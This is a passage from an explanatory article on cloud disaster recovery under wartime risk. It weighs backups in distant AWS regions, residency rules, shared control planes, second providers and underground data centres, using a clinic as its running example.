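Whether more protection is worth the money depends heavily on the chance of an attack. Suppose the clinic permanently loses its records whenever two zones fail, at a cost of $1 million. Using the earlier figure for accidents, the expected loss is $3 a year, so a backup abroad for $600 a year looks like a waste of money. Including attacks raises the expected loss to about $5,000 a year, which makes the backup cheap by comparison. AWS advises customers not to spend more on recovery than a failure would cost them, unless they have another reason such as regulation. A customer who follows that advice but leaves war out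 of the risk estimate may choose too little protection.

Christian expects customers choosing a region to start considering the risk of war alongside speed, price and legal requirements, and to spend more on cloud services as a result.

### A second region within the same attacker's reach

A copy in another region gives much weaker protection if the same enemy can attack both. Suppose, as before, that an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and an even chance of disabling a region it hits. If the attacker always strikes both regions, and the results of the two strikes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25% a year, which is once in 400 years. If the two regions face unrelated attackers, each region has a 0.5% chance of being disabled in a given year, and the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.0025%, or once in 40,000 years.

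The UAE and Bahrain were much closer to the first case. Both countries host US forces, and Iran attacked both during the same war. Their AWS regions are far enough apart that one flood or power failure would not affect both, but Kong moved its service from one to the other and lost the second region too a month later. Fortune noted that AWS's other Middle East region is in Israel, which was also at war with Iran.

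Customers therefore need to consider who might attack both places, as well as how far apart they are. AWS advised customers to move to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific, which are much farther from this war. Those places could also be attacked. Kahn reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that attacks on data centres would not be limited to the Middle East. But a clinic with copies of its data in Dubai and Frankfurt would lose both only if attacks or accidents disabled both regions before it could make another copy.

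### Residency rules and shared controls

Some customers cannot legally use a distant region. Christian writes that residency rules force them to choose between keeping all their data in the country and risking its loss to a missile, or copying it abroad and risking heavy fines. He suggests that governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups. The UAE's temporary permissions for banks were a step in this direction.

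A regulator could make such permissions more useful by approving the foreign site before an emergency and stating when the bank may use it. This would help most if the bank could also keep an up-to-date copy there in peacetime.

Customers who can use another region may still depend on systems that the two regions share. For example, theCUBE Research traced the October 2025 outage to AWS's reliance on a region in Virginia for functions such as checking users' identities and finding other services. A clinic with servers running in both Dubai and Frankfurt could be unable to use either if its staff cannot sign in. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends making a system reliable within one region before considering several, but warns customers to learn which global services their provider's regions depend on.

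AWS recommends designing systems to need as few changes as possible during a failure, which it calls static stability. Restoring a backup requires the control plane, so AWS suggests regularly restoring backups in the recovery region before any emergency. If that region's control plane fails during an emergency, the customer still has a working database from a recent backup.

The clinic also has to redirect patients' traffic to Frankfurt. AWS's Application Recovery Controller can do this without relying on the control plane. But patients' phones may have stored the old internet address and may keep trying to reach Dubai for a while after the change.

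If a DynamoDB table has a copy in another region, the database sends that copy any pending changes once the failed region comes back, according to AWS. AWS has given up on the data in its Bahrain region, so any changes there that had not been copied before the failure are presumably lost.

### A second cloud provider

Using another company's cloud protects against failures that affect all of one provider's regions. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both had outages across several regions in 2025, which probably took down applications even where customers had planned to switch to another region. Christian suggests that a large company could run its main system on AWS in the Middle East and keep an emergency copy on Azure or Google Cloud in Europe.

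A copy with a second provider can have a recovery point of a day or a few seconds, depending on how the customer makes it. The recovery time depends on whether servers are already running. The added expense comes largely from maintaining two versions of the system. A clinic that uses DynamoDB, which Azure does not offer, would have to move its records into a different database, adapt its programs and test both versions after every change. A small clinic might do better to keep only a backup with the second provider, in a format that other databases can read.

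A second provider in the same country would help a customer bound by data residency rules if an attack damaged only AWS's buildings. It would help less in a wider attack, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened Microsoft, Google and Oracle by name and claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

### Hardened and underground sites

Another approach is to make the buildings harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware reported in September that the UAE was considering underground data centres. Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, has suggested that further expansion in the Middle East might require missile defences for data centres. The UAE's existing air defences did not stop drones from hitting two AWS buildings in March.

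These measures have no recovery point or recovery time because they do not create another copy. Most individual customers could not afford them, so AWS, another provider or the government would have to pay for the construction or the defences. Customers would probably bear some of the cost through higher prices or taxes.

Servers placed underground still need electricity, network cables and cooling. Their heat has to leave the site, and generators need air and fuel. An attacker who could not reach the servers could still force the data centre to shut down by damaging equipment on the surface.

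But the disks would be more likely to survive, and engineers could recover the data later by repairing the cooling and power or moving the disks to another building. An underground site may therefore do more to preserve data than to prevent outages. It would be especially useful to a hospital or bank that cannot keep a copy abroad, provided it also had a way to keep operating during a long shutdown.
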